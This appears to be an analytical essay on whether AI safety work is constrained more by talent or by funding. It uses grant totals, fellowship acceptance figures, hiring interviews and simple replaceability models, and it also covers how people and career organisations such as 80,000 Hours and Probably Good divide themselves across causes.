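Funding is rising quickly. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expects to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures, its main funding partner, to AI work in 2026, and more from dozens of funders it advises. Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, directed just over $60 million in 2025. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*.

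Much more money may follow. The AI company Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows which causes the new donors will choose. The philosopher Peter Singer hopes the money will help people in extreme poverty, and animal charities want some of it too. A windfall for those causes would also make their workers more valuable, so it wouldn't necessarily widen the gap between AI and other causes.

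We can't tell from these totals alone whether AI risk work has more money than people to spend it. A billion dollars a year is about $900,000 for each of 1,100 workers but $100,000 for each of 10,000. Companies, universities and governments also pay many of these workers, and grants have to cover computing as well as salaries.

The shortage of grantmakers is easier to see. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety. If they handled the $1 billion alone, each would be responsible for between $17 million and $33 million a year. One more grantmaker would add less than that because colleagues already fund the most obvious projects, just as one more doctor saves fewer lives than the average doctor does. But Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals because its staff were moving to work that takes more time per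 dollar, such as recruiting founders, and it would have preferred to do both. This is direct evidence that there was work another suitable person could have done.

This shortage may not last. Longview's grantmaking team grew from 4 to 10 people in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled.

### Where the claim about talent comes from

The claim that talent, not funding, is the binding constraint on AI safety has several sources. The version that attributes it to the field's leaders comes from the February 2026 summit on existential risk, whose survey of 59 attendees appeared earlier. A constraint is *binding* if loosening it a little would increase what the field achieves, while more of everything else would add little.

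The claim about whether people or money were scarcer appears in a separate summary of memos that attendees wrote for one another, where the organisers listed it as a point of broad consensus. The survey had no question about it. An AI model drafted most of the report, and the organisers checked it. They did not publish how many memos made the claim or how many people disagreed. One reader complained that the invitations favoured one cluster of opinion, which he thought represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees had a wide range of views.

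Other evidence from late 2025 and 2026 supports this. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders on behalf of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Teichman found that employers had too few senior people to supervise juniors, even where they had money to hire. In April 2026 the organisers of a new training programme for non-researchers wrote that people were the bottleneck, not funding or ideas.

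These sources are less independent than they look. MATS and the April organisers run training programmes, so they know the subject well but also have an interest in the claim. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that its account relies heavily on material from MATS and from Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. Several sources that make the claim may therefore all be drawing on the same small group.

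The claim also doesn't specify which kinds of people are missing. The summit attendees could each name up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14, while advocacy, policy and governance ranked near the top. So the attendees could agree that talent was scarce without thinking the field needed many more technical researchers.

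### Crowded programmes and empty posts

Training programmes turn away most applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the figures for its summer 2026 cohort:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Applied to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
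| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The offer rate was highest for people interested in empirical research, at 6.4%, and lowest for computing infrastructure, at 2.2%. (Applicants could choose more than one track.) MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and entry has since become slightly easier. Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3%.

A low acceptance rate shows that a programme is popular, but it doesn't show that the rejected applicants could do the work. The MATS waiting list is better evidence. Mentors ranked 63 people whom MATS did not initially admit, half the number it initially admitted. Some of them may have fallen just short of the standard, but if most were good enough, an extra mentor would have added more than an extra applicant.

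According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. They may get too few good applicants, or fail to recognise the good ones, since reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each.

The same review expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, about twice the 2025 estimate of how many people AI safety organisations employ. Not all of them will add a full-time worker to the field, since some fellowships are part-time, some fellows leave, and others take several programmes in turn. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 links between MATS and SPAR, another research fellowship, and 13 between two AI governance programmes. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but it is one of the most prestigious programmes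 and probably places more of its alumni than most.

Capacity is growing too. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026 and added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field.

These programmes don't quickly produce what employers mostly want. The table lists the shortages that *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found, with the strength of the evidence.

| Kind of work | Who is scarce | Evidence |
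|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Senior researchers, research managers, security specialists | Interviews and job listings |
| Policy and governance | People with both technical and policy knowledge, experienced political operators | Thin, and some of it unpublished |
| Operations and field-building | Heads of operations, chiefs of staff, people who know the field well | Interviews and several employers' accounts |
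| Grantmaking | People able to judge projects | Direct statements from funders |
| Founding organisations | Possibly founders | No solid data |

Job adverts show the same preference for experience. At eight AI safety organisations, 46% of the open roles in *AIS Hiring Snapshot* had an explicitly senior title and only 6% were clearly open to people early in their careers. Employers fill many senior posts without advertising them, so the real imbalance may be larger.

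### Eighteen people trying to move in

Interviews from 2026 suggest that many experienced people don't find work in AI safety easily, even if employers need them. The researchers spoke to 18 professionals who were trying to enter the field or had already done so, and to 7 organisation leaders and talent practitioners. The interviewees had 15 years of experience on average, in fields such as technology, law, government and consulting. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt the move.

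One employer received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Reviewers reportedly spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each application, so reading all 670 would take roughly 6 to 56 hours. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance immediately. Even so, positions stayed open for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

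A senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who didn't know their earlier work. The researchers estimated that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, the unsuccessful applicants spend 1,996 hours in total. Even if 90% of the applications were low-effort AI output, about 200 hours of serious work would have gone into failed applications.

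Employers had reasons to be cautious. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Recruiters also met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own CVs.

These interviews show that at least some employers leave posts open while turning away experienced people, and they suggest several causes that a survey might miss. They can't show how common the problem is. Most of the 18 interviewees came forward after the researchers published an earlier article on hiring difficulties, which probably attracted people who were having difficulties. The researchers also didn't separate people who had succeeded from people still looking. Seven interviewees described reaching a point where they could no longer sustain the effort, but even if the 18 had been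 a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 64%.

The interviews also can't show that the rejected professionals would have done well, which depends partly on how quickly outsiders can learn the field. Participants in the researchers' first article, *AI safety is maturing*, thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist roles in weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years. An organiser of the training programme for non-researchers disagreed. In his experience, newcomers can take months to learn the field and often fail, and those in small organisations make poor strategic decisions until they have learned it. If the participants are right, employers could end much of the shortage by changing how they hire, but if the organiser is right, one more experienced outsider adds much less in the first year than employers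 would expect from their CV.

### If someone else would take the job

How much good a new recruit does by taking a job in the field depends partly on whether someone else would have taken it. As with Amy and Bob, the value of taking a post is the difference between your work and the next candidate's, plus the good that candidate does elsewhere because you freed them. In his example of Sophie, MacAskill counts only the difference, though he allows in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated.

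When you take a job, how much the runner-up adds elsewhere depends on whether other posts would have stayed empty. Suppose you would produce 10 units in one AI safety post and the runner-up would produce 9. If you take it, the runner-up moves to a second post and produces 6. If a third person would otherwise have filled the second post and produced 5, that person leaves the field and your arrival adds only 2 units (16 instead of 14). If the second post would otherwise have stayed empty, your arrival adds 7 (16 instead of 9). So people are much less replaceable in a field where jobs would otherwise go unfilled, even if they beat hundreds of other applicants.

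The same point weakens the old case for earning to give. MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate's donations could pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one where the graduate would otherwise work, which made donating 20 times as valuable. He also guessed that half the benefit of the graduate's own charity work would have happened without them, which doubled the advantage to 40-fold. If the charity post would otherwise have stayed empty, the advantage would fall back to 20-fold.

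*How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (80,000 Hours, 2019) uses randomly generated applicants to estimate how far ahead of the runner-up the best candidate is likely to be. If ability follows a bell curve, the gap shrinks as more people apply and levels out at about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability is log-normal, with a few people far better than the rest, the gap can grow, so the best applicant can be harder to replace in a very competitive job. This is because a larger pool contains more people close to the top but is also more likely to contain someone exceptional.

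Whether the gap grows depends on how much ability varies. In the simulations, the gap stays constant when sigma, which measures the spread of the log-normal curve, is 0.4. Hunter and colleagues found variation in highly complex jobs equivalent to a sigma of about 0.46, only slightly higher. The main log-normal simulation seems to use a sigma of 1, which makes the standard deviation of output 131% of the average, compared with 48% in Hunter's complex jobs. So the gap may grow for outstanding researchers, but there is little reason to expect this in most jobs.

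80,000 Hours was unsure whether the analysis held, and listed several reasons why real gaps might be smaller. People who would be terrible at a job or are overqualified for it rarely apply. Employers also make mistakes in judging applicants, which shrinks the expected gap between the two they rank highest. An organisation that hires ten people at once loses much less by missing one of them. In the log-normal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates is a twentieth of the gap between the first and second.

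Employers think the gap between their first and second choices is substantial. In a 2024 survey of effective altruist leaders, the median respondent valued the first-choice candidate for a typical junior post at $50,000 more than the second choice. This is what employers believe when they make an offer, and the actual difference in performance may be larger or smaller.

### One more applicant, hire or founder

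A field can reject hundreds of applicants and still be short of people. Suppose it has ten research leads, each of whom can supervise four juniors. A lead produces 2 units of research a year and a supervised junior produces 1, so the field produces 60. Four hundred people apply for the 40 junior places, and 100 of them could do the work. Funders would pay for twice as many staff, but no more leads are available.

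Sixty capable applicants are therefore out of work in the field, while every employer complains of a shortage. What another person adds depends on the role they fill:

| Addition | What changes | Extra units a year |
|---|---|---|
| A junior applicant of the usual standard | Someone equally good misses out | 0 |
| An exceptional junior applicant | 1.5 units replace 1 | 0.5 |
| A fifth junior on one team | Thinner supervision cuts each junior's output to 0.85 | 0.25 |
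| A research lead from outside the field | The lead's own work, plus four juniors who now have a supervisor | 6 |
| A founder who brings in two such leads | Two complete new teams | 12 |
| A founder who hires two existing leads | Two teams change employer | 0 |

The founder's 12 units also assume that the new organisation succeeds. If only one in four produced anything, the expected gain would be 3 units, less than a lead adds by joining an established employer. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that at most a few dozen AI safety organisations start each year and that perhaps only a few have much impact. Anyone who says the field needs founders should therefore explain whom the new organisations would employ and why those people aren't already working on the problem.

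All of these figures leave out what each person would otherwise have done. A junior who adds nothing by applying to AI safety could still do useful work in another cause, while a lead might have to give up valuable work.

The example resembles what Teichman heard from technical organisations. Their senior researchers could each supervise only a few people, so the organisations looked for recruits who needed little supervision. They relied on recommendations from trusted colleagues because they couldn't risk mistakes. But some larger organisations had room for more staff, and only internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. Another lead wouldn't have helped there until someone raised the limit.

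Readers need to judge AI work by the roles they could realistically get. The best reason to train junior applicants is that some could become leads, but that takes years.

### If AI learns to do the research

Those years may be too many if AI systems soon do the research themselves. Respondents to the summit survey estimated when AI could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2033, and the median among those who answered a second question was a 25% chance by 2030. Many of those jobs involve physical work. One respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, and safety researchers work mostly on computers. These answers are from February 2026, and AI has advanced rapidly since then.

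Suppose someone can either start now and produce 1 unit a year, or train for four years and then produce 3. Their best choice depends on how long human work in that role remains useful:

| Years until AI replaces the work | Units if they start now | Units if they train first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 15 | 15 | 33 |

Someone who thinks 5 and 15 years are equally likely should expect 10 units from starting now and 18 from training. A short forecast isn't automatically a reason to start now, because training produces so much more if the forecast is wrong.

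The case for hurrying also assumes that work matters more if AI arrives soon. There would be less time to prepare and fewer people ready to help, so each year of work might affect the outcome more. If AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 or 15 years, starting now is better only when a year of work in the 5-year scenario is worth more than nine times as much as a year in the 15-year one. If the 5-year scenario has an 80% chance, a year of work in it needs to be worth just over twice as much. People who disagree only about when AI will arrive can therefore give opposite career advice.

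Hurrying also makes more sense for work that people can learn quickly. The organisers of the programme for non-researchers argued that motivated juniors can pick up useful skills fast, even if transformative AI is less than three years away. They added that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work, which would favour people who manage projects, recruit staff or found organisations.

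A late entrant may not add much, because the field will probably be larger by then. At the growth rates estimated earlier, it would be 2.1 to 3.8 times its present size after four years. New recruits also need help from senior staff, who may have the least time to spare just before a critical period.

The organisations Teichman interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years, or between about 2027 and 2030. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2026 would graduate at the end of that period. Senior engineers were getting much better results from AI tools than juniors, who often accepted poor code without noticing its flaws. If that continues, experience will become more valuable as AI improves, at least until AI no longer needs people to direct it.

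These are employers' expectations, and nobody has tested how reliable such expectations are. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up, Teichman had not formally checked, but thought the general types of researcher it described were still useful, with some changes in emphasis.

In the example of the ten leads, suppose AI agents could do the work of four juniors for each lead. An additional lead would still add 6 units without hiring anyone, and an additional junior would add nothing. Employers would have good reason to stop hiring juniors, even though today's juniors would become leads in five or ten years. That would be harmless if AI could replace the leads by then, but if progress slowed, the field would have stopped training future leads, the people it was shortest of.

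## Whether people and organisations sort themselves across causes

Defenders of the second reply predict that people unsuited to AI will work on something else. Because wages don't track the value of their work, these people have to judge for themselves where they are relatively useful, and many do so by looking at the people around them.

### Comparing yourself with the wrong people

According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about comparative advantage in careers, people often make the mistake of comparing themselves with their friends instead of the whole community.

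Suppose a community of 2,000 people needs 30 founders, and Nadia would be the 12th best. If her six closest friends are all among the 11 people ahead of her, she would be the worst founder in her own circle. She may decide that she isn't suited to founding organisations, although the community needs 18 founders who would be worse at it than she is.

Even the whole community can be too small a comparison group if outsiders would take the same jobs. The Forum post gives the example of development economists at the United Nations. An effective altruist might be the best candidate in the movement for such a job and still add little, because the world already has plenty of development economists.

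Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that AI safety now has its own training programmes and that many people join because they care about AI, not because of effective altruism. Olvera thinks it is becoming a separate movement. If so, a member of the effective altruism community who wants to work in AI safety should compare themselves with everyone who might apply. In a cause that still recruits mostly from within effective altruism, the same person may be much harder to replace.

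### Filling a gap until someone better arrives

Comparative advantage also changes as new people join. A commenter under the Forum post illustrated this with three people, C, D and E. C is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research. C takes an operations job because the community is short of operations staff, and D goes into research. E, who is better than C at operations, joins later, when C would find it hard to move back to research. The commenter concluded that C should have gone into research from the start.

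Another commenter replied that the community benefits from C's operations work until E arrives, and that it might take some modelling to see which effect is larger. The following figures, in units of value a year, fit the example. There is one operations post and any number of research posts.

| | Operations | Research |
|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 3.5 |
| D | 4 | 2 |
| E | 8 | 2 |

Before E arrives, the best arrangement is C in operations and D in research, for a total of 8. Once E arrives, the best arrangement is E in operations and C and D in research, for a total of 13.5. But if C can't leave operations and E has to do research, the total is only 10. The next table shows the combined results over ten years.

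| Plan | E arrives after 3 years | E arrives after 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| C takes the operations post and stays | 94 | 84 |
| The post stays empty until E arrives | 111 | 71 |
| D takes the post, then moves to research | 117 | 87 |

So the first commenter is right that C should avoid operations if E arrives within about six years, but wrong if E takes longer. The best plan in both columns is for D to fill the gap, even though C would be better at the job, because D can leave when E arrives. If D got stuck too, the totals would fall to 89 and 79, the worst result in the first column and the second worst in the other. People who can easily do something else later are therefore well suited to filling a temporary shortage. One participant in the discussion similarly suggested that people with broad skills might act as "flexible human capital".

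The first commenter went much further, concluding that by the time anyone is ready to follow 80,000 Hours' advice, it will almost certainly no longer be their best option. An 80,000 Hours staff member thought this was far too strong, because the organisation already tried to allow for such changes, but agreed to use its next talent survey to ask about shortages further in the future.

AI risk work could produce many people in C's position. Someone who would have become outstanding in global health might take an ordinary AI job because few people are available now, only for hundreds of better-qualified people to enter the field later. This danger is smaller for a manager or an accountant, whose skills are useful in almost any cause.

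### Trading places

The Forum post also considers people who disagree about which cause matters most, using two invented people, Allison and Bettina. Allison thinks animal suffering is the most important problem, but she has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy. Bettina now thinks AI is vastly more important, but she trained as an economist and used to campaign for farm animals. Each would do more good in the cause the other prefers.

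Suppose each person would produce 4 units of work a year in the cause she prefers and 10 in the cause the other prefers. The table shows the total work in each cause.

| | Bettina works on AI | Bettina works on animals |
|---|---|---|
| Allison works on animals | Animals 4, AI 4 | Animals 14, AI 0 |
| Allison works on AI | Animals 0, AI 14 | Animals 10, AI 10 |

Each cause gets 4 units if both women follow their convictions and 10 if they swap. Both should prefer the swap, however much they disagree about the value of the two causes. The post calls this *talent trading* and argues that the whole community should do more of it.

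But each has a reason to back out. If Allison cares only about animals, she does more for them by staying in animal welfare, whether Bettina stays in AI (4 units instead of 0) or switches (14 instead of 10). Bettina has the same reason to stay in AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, unlike the case of Priya and Sam, who wanted the same outcome.

*Moral trade* is the philosopher Toby Ord's term for an exchange that people can make because their moral views differ. He distinguishes two kinds of trust that it requires. Allison has to trust that Bettina will do her part, and also that Bettina would not have done the same thing without the deal. When the trade involves careers, the first is easy to check because Allison can see where Bettina works, though either of them could change jobs a few years later. The second is harder to check. If Bettina used to campaign for farm animals, she might have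 returned to animal welfare anyway, and Allison would have given up her own cause for nothing.

A swap also has to be good enough for both sides. If Bettina would produce only 3 units in animal welfare, the swap would reduce the work on animals from 4 units to 3, and Allison should refuse unless Bettina makes up the difference with a donation. The Forum post proposes a similar arrangement as the more practical option, in which someone who leaves a cause finds a donor willing to compensate it with money. The post says that direct swaps are probably unworkable in most cases, and it gives no example of two people who have made one.

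The other common objection is that people may do poor work in a cause they don't much believe in. The post answers that many effective altruists have changed causes at least once, so their motivation must be somewhat flexible. With these numbers, Allison could lose more than half her productivity in AI and still do more there than Bettina. But if she were only 1.3 times as productive as Bettina, a drop of about 23% would remove her advantage. Because ability in most jobs varies much less than in this example, the objection is stronger than the post allows.

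Many people don't need a trade. If Allison thinks a unit of AI work is worth more than 0.4 units of animal work, she should move to AI even without a promise from Bettina. People with moderate views can work on whichever cause suits their abilities, and such people seem to be common. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, about 70% of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health and poverty, so at least 40% or so must have rated both highly.

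A further limit, according to the Forum post, is that people's talents, values and motivations tend to go together. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning is more likely than most to worry about AI, so there may be few Allisons and Bettinas to match.

### Where people have gone

A good test of the second reply would compare where people work with how well they would have done elsewhere. The community's surveys cover priorities and sometimes jobs, but they don't measure ability, so they can show whether people have spread out across causes but not whether the right people went to each one.

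People had clearly spread out by 2019. Todd estimates that 18% of the most engaged members worked on AI that year, so more than four-fifths did something else. Rethink Priorities found in that year's community survey that 58% of respondents wanted to work in a cause effective altruists favour. Respondents most often wanted to enter AI risk, other existential risks and climate change. They most often already studied or worked in AI risk and "meta" work, such as building the movement. So climate change attracted more interest than work, perhaps because the movement had few climate jobs.

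The 2024 survey measured people's priorities, which are a poor proxy for their jobs, but its results don't suggest that everyone was converging on AI. About 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and 21% for animal welfare. Ratings of both AI risk and animal welfare had risen since 2022, and every cause listed was a top priority for some respondents.

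People with jobs in the movement favour AI more strongly. A comment under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports older survey answers from more than 500 people who worked at effective altruist organisations and about 800 who worked directly on a cause. Both groups rated AI risk and biosecurity highest. This could be because people who care about AI look harder for such jobs, because employers prefer them, or because employees adopt their colleagues' views. Only the first would be the sorting that defenders describe, and even then people would be sorting themselves by belief rather than ability.

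All these surveys predate the 2025 change at 80,000 Hours, and more recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. In a 2026 Forum discussion, one member who works outside AI wrote that many people like them agree that AI is the most important issue of our time but don't plan to start over. These people already have doctorates, contacts and jobs in other fields, in many cases because they followed the movement's advice a decade ago.

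This is what we would expect if the second reply is right. But the same member said that they and others now gain less from the community because its conferences are full of people working on AI. They said these people may do better at conferences on global health or economics, and worried that the movement was losing those best equipped to correct its course. So people can sort themselves correctly while the community becomes narrower, because those who choose other causes stop taking part.

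The member also said that funding for projects outside AI had dried up, but another participant disputed this with figures. Coefficient Giving had raised its funding for GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 from $100 million to $275 million, and one job board had listed 148 roles in four days, only 10 of them explicitly in AI safety. The member admitted overstating the point, but said that small grants and fellowships for individuals still felt much scarcer than five years earlier. So there are plenty of jobs for people who choose other causes, though those people may not hear about them.

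### Sorting within AI, and what applicants learn from rejection

Even within AI safety, people don't always end up in the work that most needs them. Clay (2025) argues in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* that almost all of the field's entry programmes are for researchers, even though its leaders broadly agree that research is not the most neglected kind of work. Clay had completed a selective fellowship for pre-university students, then spent six months applying unsuccessfully to one programme after another.

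Clay describes a cycle that keeps this going. Young people aim for research because that is what the programmes offer. Graduates can then show employers that they share the field's values. This also helps them get jobs in management, policy or communications, although exceptional researchers are unlikely to be exceptional at those jobs too. Someone better suited to running an organisation may never get a chance to show it.

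Clay's argument draws on personal experience and conversations with about two dozen people, so it can't show how many people end up in the wrong role. But it raises a problem for the second reply, because if a field tests people only for research, those who fail learn nothing about whether they would be good at its other jobs, let alone whether they should leave for another cause.

Rejected applicants may not learn much about whether they could do good research. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fellowship, 300 of them could do good work, and the programme makes 50 offers, 45 of them to capable people. Of the 950 it rejects, 255 are capable, so rejection lowers an applicant's chance of being capable only from 30% to about 27%. Whether rejected applicants give up will depend more on their confidence and savings than on their ability.

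Organisers know about this problem. One field-builder wrote in 2026 that their organisation had tried to word its decisions to encourage applicants whose strengths might lie elsewhere to consider other options, and applicants likely to read too much into a rejection to keep trying. The aim is sensible, but wording can do little if everyone gets the same message, because unsuited and underconfident applicants can't easily tell which group they belong to. Telling applicants how far they got would help more. At MATS, for instance, applicants whom a mentor had ranked but who didn't get a place would learn that they were in the top 9%.

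Some employers do this in part, and at least one gives rejected applicants general feedback by stage. But in the 2026 interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety, seven people complained about a lack of useful feedback, and nine candidates said they didn't know which signals employers were looking for. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. In a separate comment, someone with over 20 years in public health said several people had told them that former government employees are too rigid for AI work. An applicant rejected for that reason would leave the field, but not because they had a comparative advantage elsewhere.

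A reader doubted that people with long experience in public health or in feeding the homeless should switch to AI. The field-builder replied that not everyone should, but that a lot of people should, and mentioned two doctors with strong public-health backgrounds who were doing exceptional work on AI risk. These examples show that such a move can succeed, but not how often it does, since an organiser is much more likely to know the people who stayed than those who tried and left.

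### Which organisation should cover the other causes?

Defenders can apply the second reply to organisations as well as people. When 80,000 Hours announced its new focus in 2025, it pointed readers interested in other causes to Probably Good, which gives career advice across many causes, and Animal Advocacy Careers, which specialises in helping animals. It also thought there was room for a new careers service for biosecurity and nuclear security. A member of its job board team said that, roughly, the 80,000 Hours board covered existential risk, Probably Good's covered global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers' covered animals.

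Critics thought the wrong organisation was specialising in AI. Rocky, whose comment the first section described, said a newcomer would lack 80,000 Hours' thirteen years of refinement, high position in search results, trust within the community and familiar name. Rocky suggested launching the AI work under a new name instead. Another critic argued that the movement should have at least one organisation that advises on careers across all causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate.

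A third commenter pointed out that the same argument works for AI, since the movement also needs an excellent careers service for AI risk quickly, and 80,000 Hours is the obvious candidate to provide it. The commenter suggested asking which gap would do more damage over the next one to three years, and which would be easier for someone else to fill.

Organisations face the same problem as Carlie and Dave. Suppose 80,000 Hours would produce 100 units of value by advising on AI or 60 by advising on everything else, and a smaller organisation would produce 20 on AI or 10 on everything else. The total is highest if 80,000 Hours takes AI and the smaller organisation takes the rest, which gives 110 units instead of 80. But if the smaller organisation could produce 70 units on AI, perhaps because the field already has its own money and training programmes, 80,000 Hours should keep the broad service,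 for a total of 130 instead of 110. The critics' point about 80,000 Hours' audience and reputation doesn't settle which work it should do, because those assets are valuable for AI advice as well.

80,000 Hours answered Rocky along these lines. It had considered a separate AI website and might still create one, but the main decision was how to use what it already had. It also wanted to be honest with readers about how urgent it thought AI was. It acknowledged real risks to the wider community, and said that announcing the change would help others plan around it.

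### What the other organisations have done since

Probably Good's *We grew ~10x last year* (2026) reports that in about a year and a half the organisation helped more than 85 people move into high-impact careers, 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period, which implies about five in that period. It held over 500 advising calls, its job board now gets more than 150,000 clicks on roles a year, and its newsletter has over 13,000 subscribers. It tries to estimate how many of the career changes would have happened anyway, but calls this work in progress.

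Probably Good's growth began before 80,000 Hours announced its change. Open Philanthropy's *Probably Good — General Support (2024)* records a grant of $2 million over two years, which Probably Good received in late 2024 to expand. Open Philanthropy had previously given it about $1 million in total, so the new grant provided roughly that much each year. The change at 80,000 Hours may have sent Probably Good more readers, but it can't have prompted the grant unless Open Philanthropy knew of the plan in advance.

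Rocky's doubts about the short term still look reasonable. Probably Good's 500 calls average about 85 a quarter, though the current rate is probably higher because it had to rebuild its advising service first. The four advisers at 80,000 Hours planned about 300 calls for a single quarter. 80,000 Hours' *Work with us* says that over 10 million people have read the organisation's work and more than 3,000 have reported significantly changing their career plans because of it. 80,000 Hours also says it was still one of the main ways people discovered effective altruism between 2023 and mid-2025. A person who has never heard of effective altruism is therefore still likely to come across the AI advice first, and may hear of Probably Good only through a referral.

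Animal Advocacy Careers is smaller. In a comment under *Why you should apply for career advising*, someone from the organisation said that its advising had led to only eight known career changes in the year covered by its 2024 review, though some were very valuable. Open Philanthropy gave it $1.5 million in 2025, after earlier grants of $500,000 and $432,000.

Funding for this kind of work then increased sharply. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) says that the fund responsible for careers and effective giving had nearly three times its usual budget for the year. Career organisations had made up only about 20% of the fund's grants, according to *Request for Proposals*, which announced its first open call for such organisations. Coefficient Giving expected to award about $5 million through the call and awarded about $13.1 million, to 28 organisations. It had estimated a 25% chance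 of receiving more than 40 applications, and received 474. Thirteen of the grants went to organisations that help people across causes. Most of the rest went to specialists, above all in global health and development.

The best evidence that organisations respond to gaps comes from what happened after 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus. About a year later, the money available for other career services had grown severalfold, and many groups were ready to use it, some well outside effective altruism. Coefficient Giving's *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026) explicitly connects the two, calling Probably Good "an increasingly valuable resource" for young people interested in global health and animal welfare now that 80,000 Hours focuses on AI.

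But the organisations had help in dividing up the causes. One funder, Coefficient Giving, supports Probably Good, Animal Advocacy Careers and most of the new projects, and it looked at what was missing before choosing which to fund. This resembles the portfolio approach more than it resembles individuals following their comparative advantage. The division also depends on Coefficient Giving's continued funding.

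### Experienced people in other causes

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours narrowed its service again. Its job board stopped listing mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change, according to *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026). It still lists them in biosecurity, nuclear security, research on humanity's largest strategic questions, and building effective altruism. It also still lists junior roles in the three affected causes, and planned to accept slightly more of them. One Forum commenter described the change as switching off mid-career and senior roles in causes other than AI, which is partly right.

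Saving effort doesn't seem to have been the motive, since 80,000 Hours had said in 2025 that listing jobs outside AI took little away from finding jobs in it. The job board's manager now argued that rapid progress in AI had created an "all-hands-on-deck situation", and that experienced people would do significantly more good in AI. The manager valued the junior roles largely because they teach skills that people could later use to work on AI, but acknowledged that the charities offering them see their value differently.

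One objection is that some people are better suited to other causes. According to the announcement, "a person's fit for a role type usually doesn't depend on its cause area", since every cause needs operations, strategy and communications. This reasonably describes many jobs, but it undermines the second reply, which assumes that people differ widely in how useful they would be in different causes. In the earlier model, if AI work were three times as valuable as other work, and one standard deviation of the ratio between a person's productivity elsewhere and in AI were a factor of only 1.3, about one person in 70,000 should work on another cause.

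The claim is also least plausible for the people it affects. A recent graduate might do equally well as an assistant at a malaria charity or an AI policy group, but someone who has spent 20 years earning the trust of health ministries would lose much of their value by moving. 80,000 Hours recognised this when it advised a reader to choose a senior post in international development over a junior one in technology policy. The job board has therefore dropped the roles where comparative advantage gives people the strongest reason to stay outside AI, while keeping those where they would lose least by moving.

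80,000 Hours accepts that its bar will exclude some people's best options. It says it could be wrong about the relative value of AI work, and it now links more prominently to Probably Good, Animal Advocacy Careers and another board for jobs in effective altruism. It also points out that most of its users had already made their choice. Since the 2025 change, about 88% had clicked only or mostly on AI-related roles, 8% only or mostly on others, and 4% on a balance of the two. Those figures show what interests visitors to a site known for recommending AI work, but not which work would suit them.

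Experienced people who want to work on other causes have fewer places to go for advice than students do. Coefficient Giving describes Probably Good as best for students and people early in their careers, although its job board is open to everyone. For those further on, it recommends High Impact Professionals, citing the example of Simon Ling, a senior children's doctor. A staff member at 80,000 Hours referred Ling to High Impact Professionals' six-week programme, and he went on to run a charity that helps doctors do more good. High Impact Professionals delivered all its programmes in 2025 with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff. It has since hired two directors, and Coefficient Giving aimed its 2026 call partly at services for mid-career and senior people, so more help should soon be available. The July announcement does not include the number of experienced people who used to find jobs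 in other causes through 80,000 Hours, and how much more help those causes need depends on that number.
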